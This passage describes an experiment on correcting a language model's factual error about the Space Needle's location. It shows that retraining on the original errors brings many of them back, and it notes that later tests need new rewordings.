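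Finally, the developer retrains the model on the original errors for 100 of the buildings and asks about the other 100. The original error returns for 58 of them, including the Space Needle. A second copy of the model had learned different errors about the second 100 buildings before receiving the same correction and retraining. It gives the first copy's errors for only 6 of them. The first copy's weights must therefore have kept many of the original answers, and the Space Needle's correction is a redirection.

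The developer could now add questions about visiting the tower to the training set, along with statements that it is not in Portland. The next round of testing would need new rewordings, because training on the old ones could be enough for the model to pass them.
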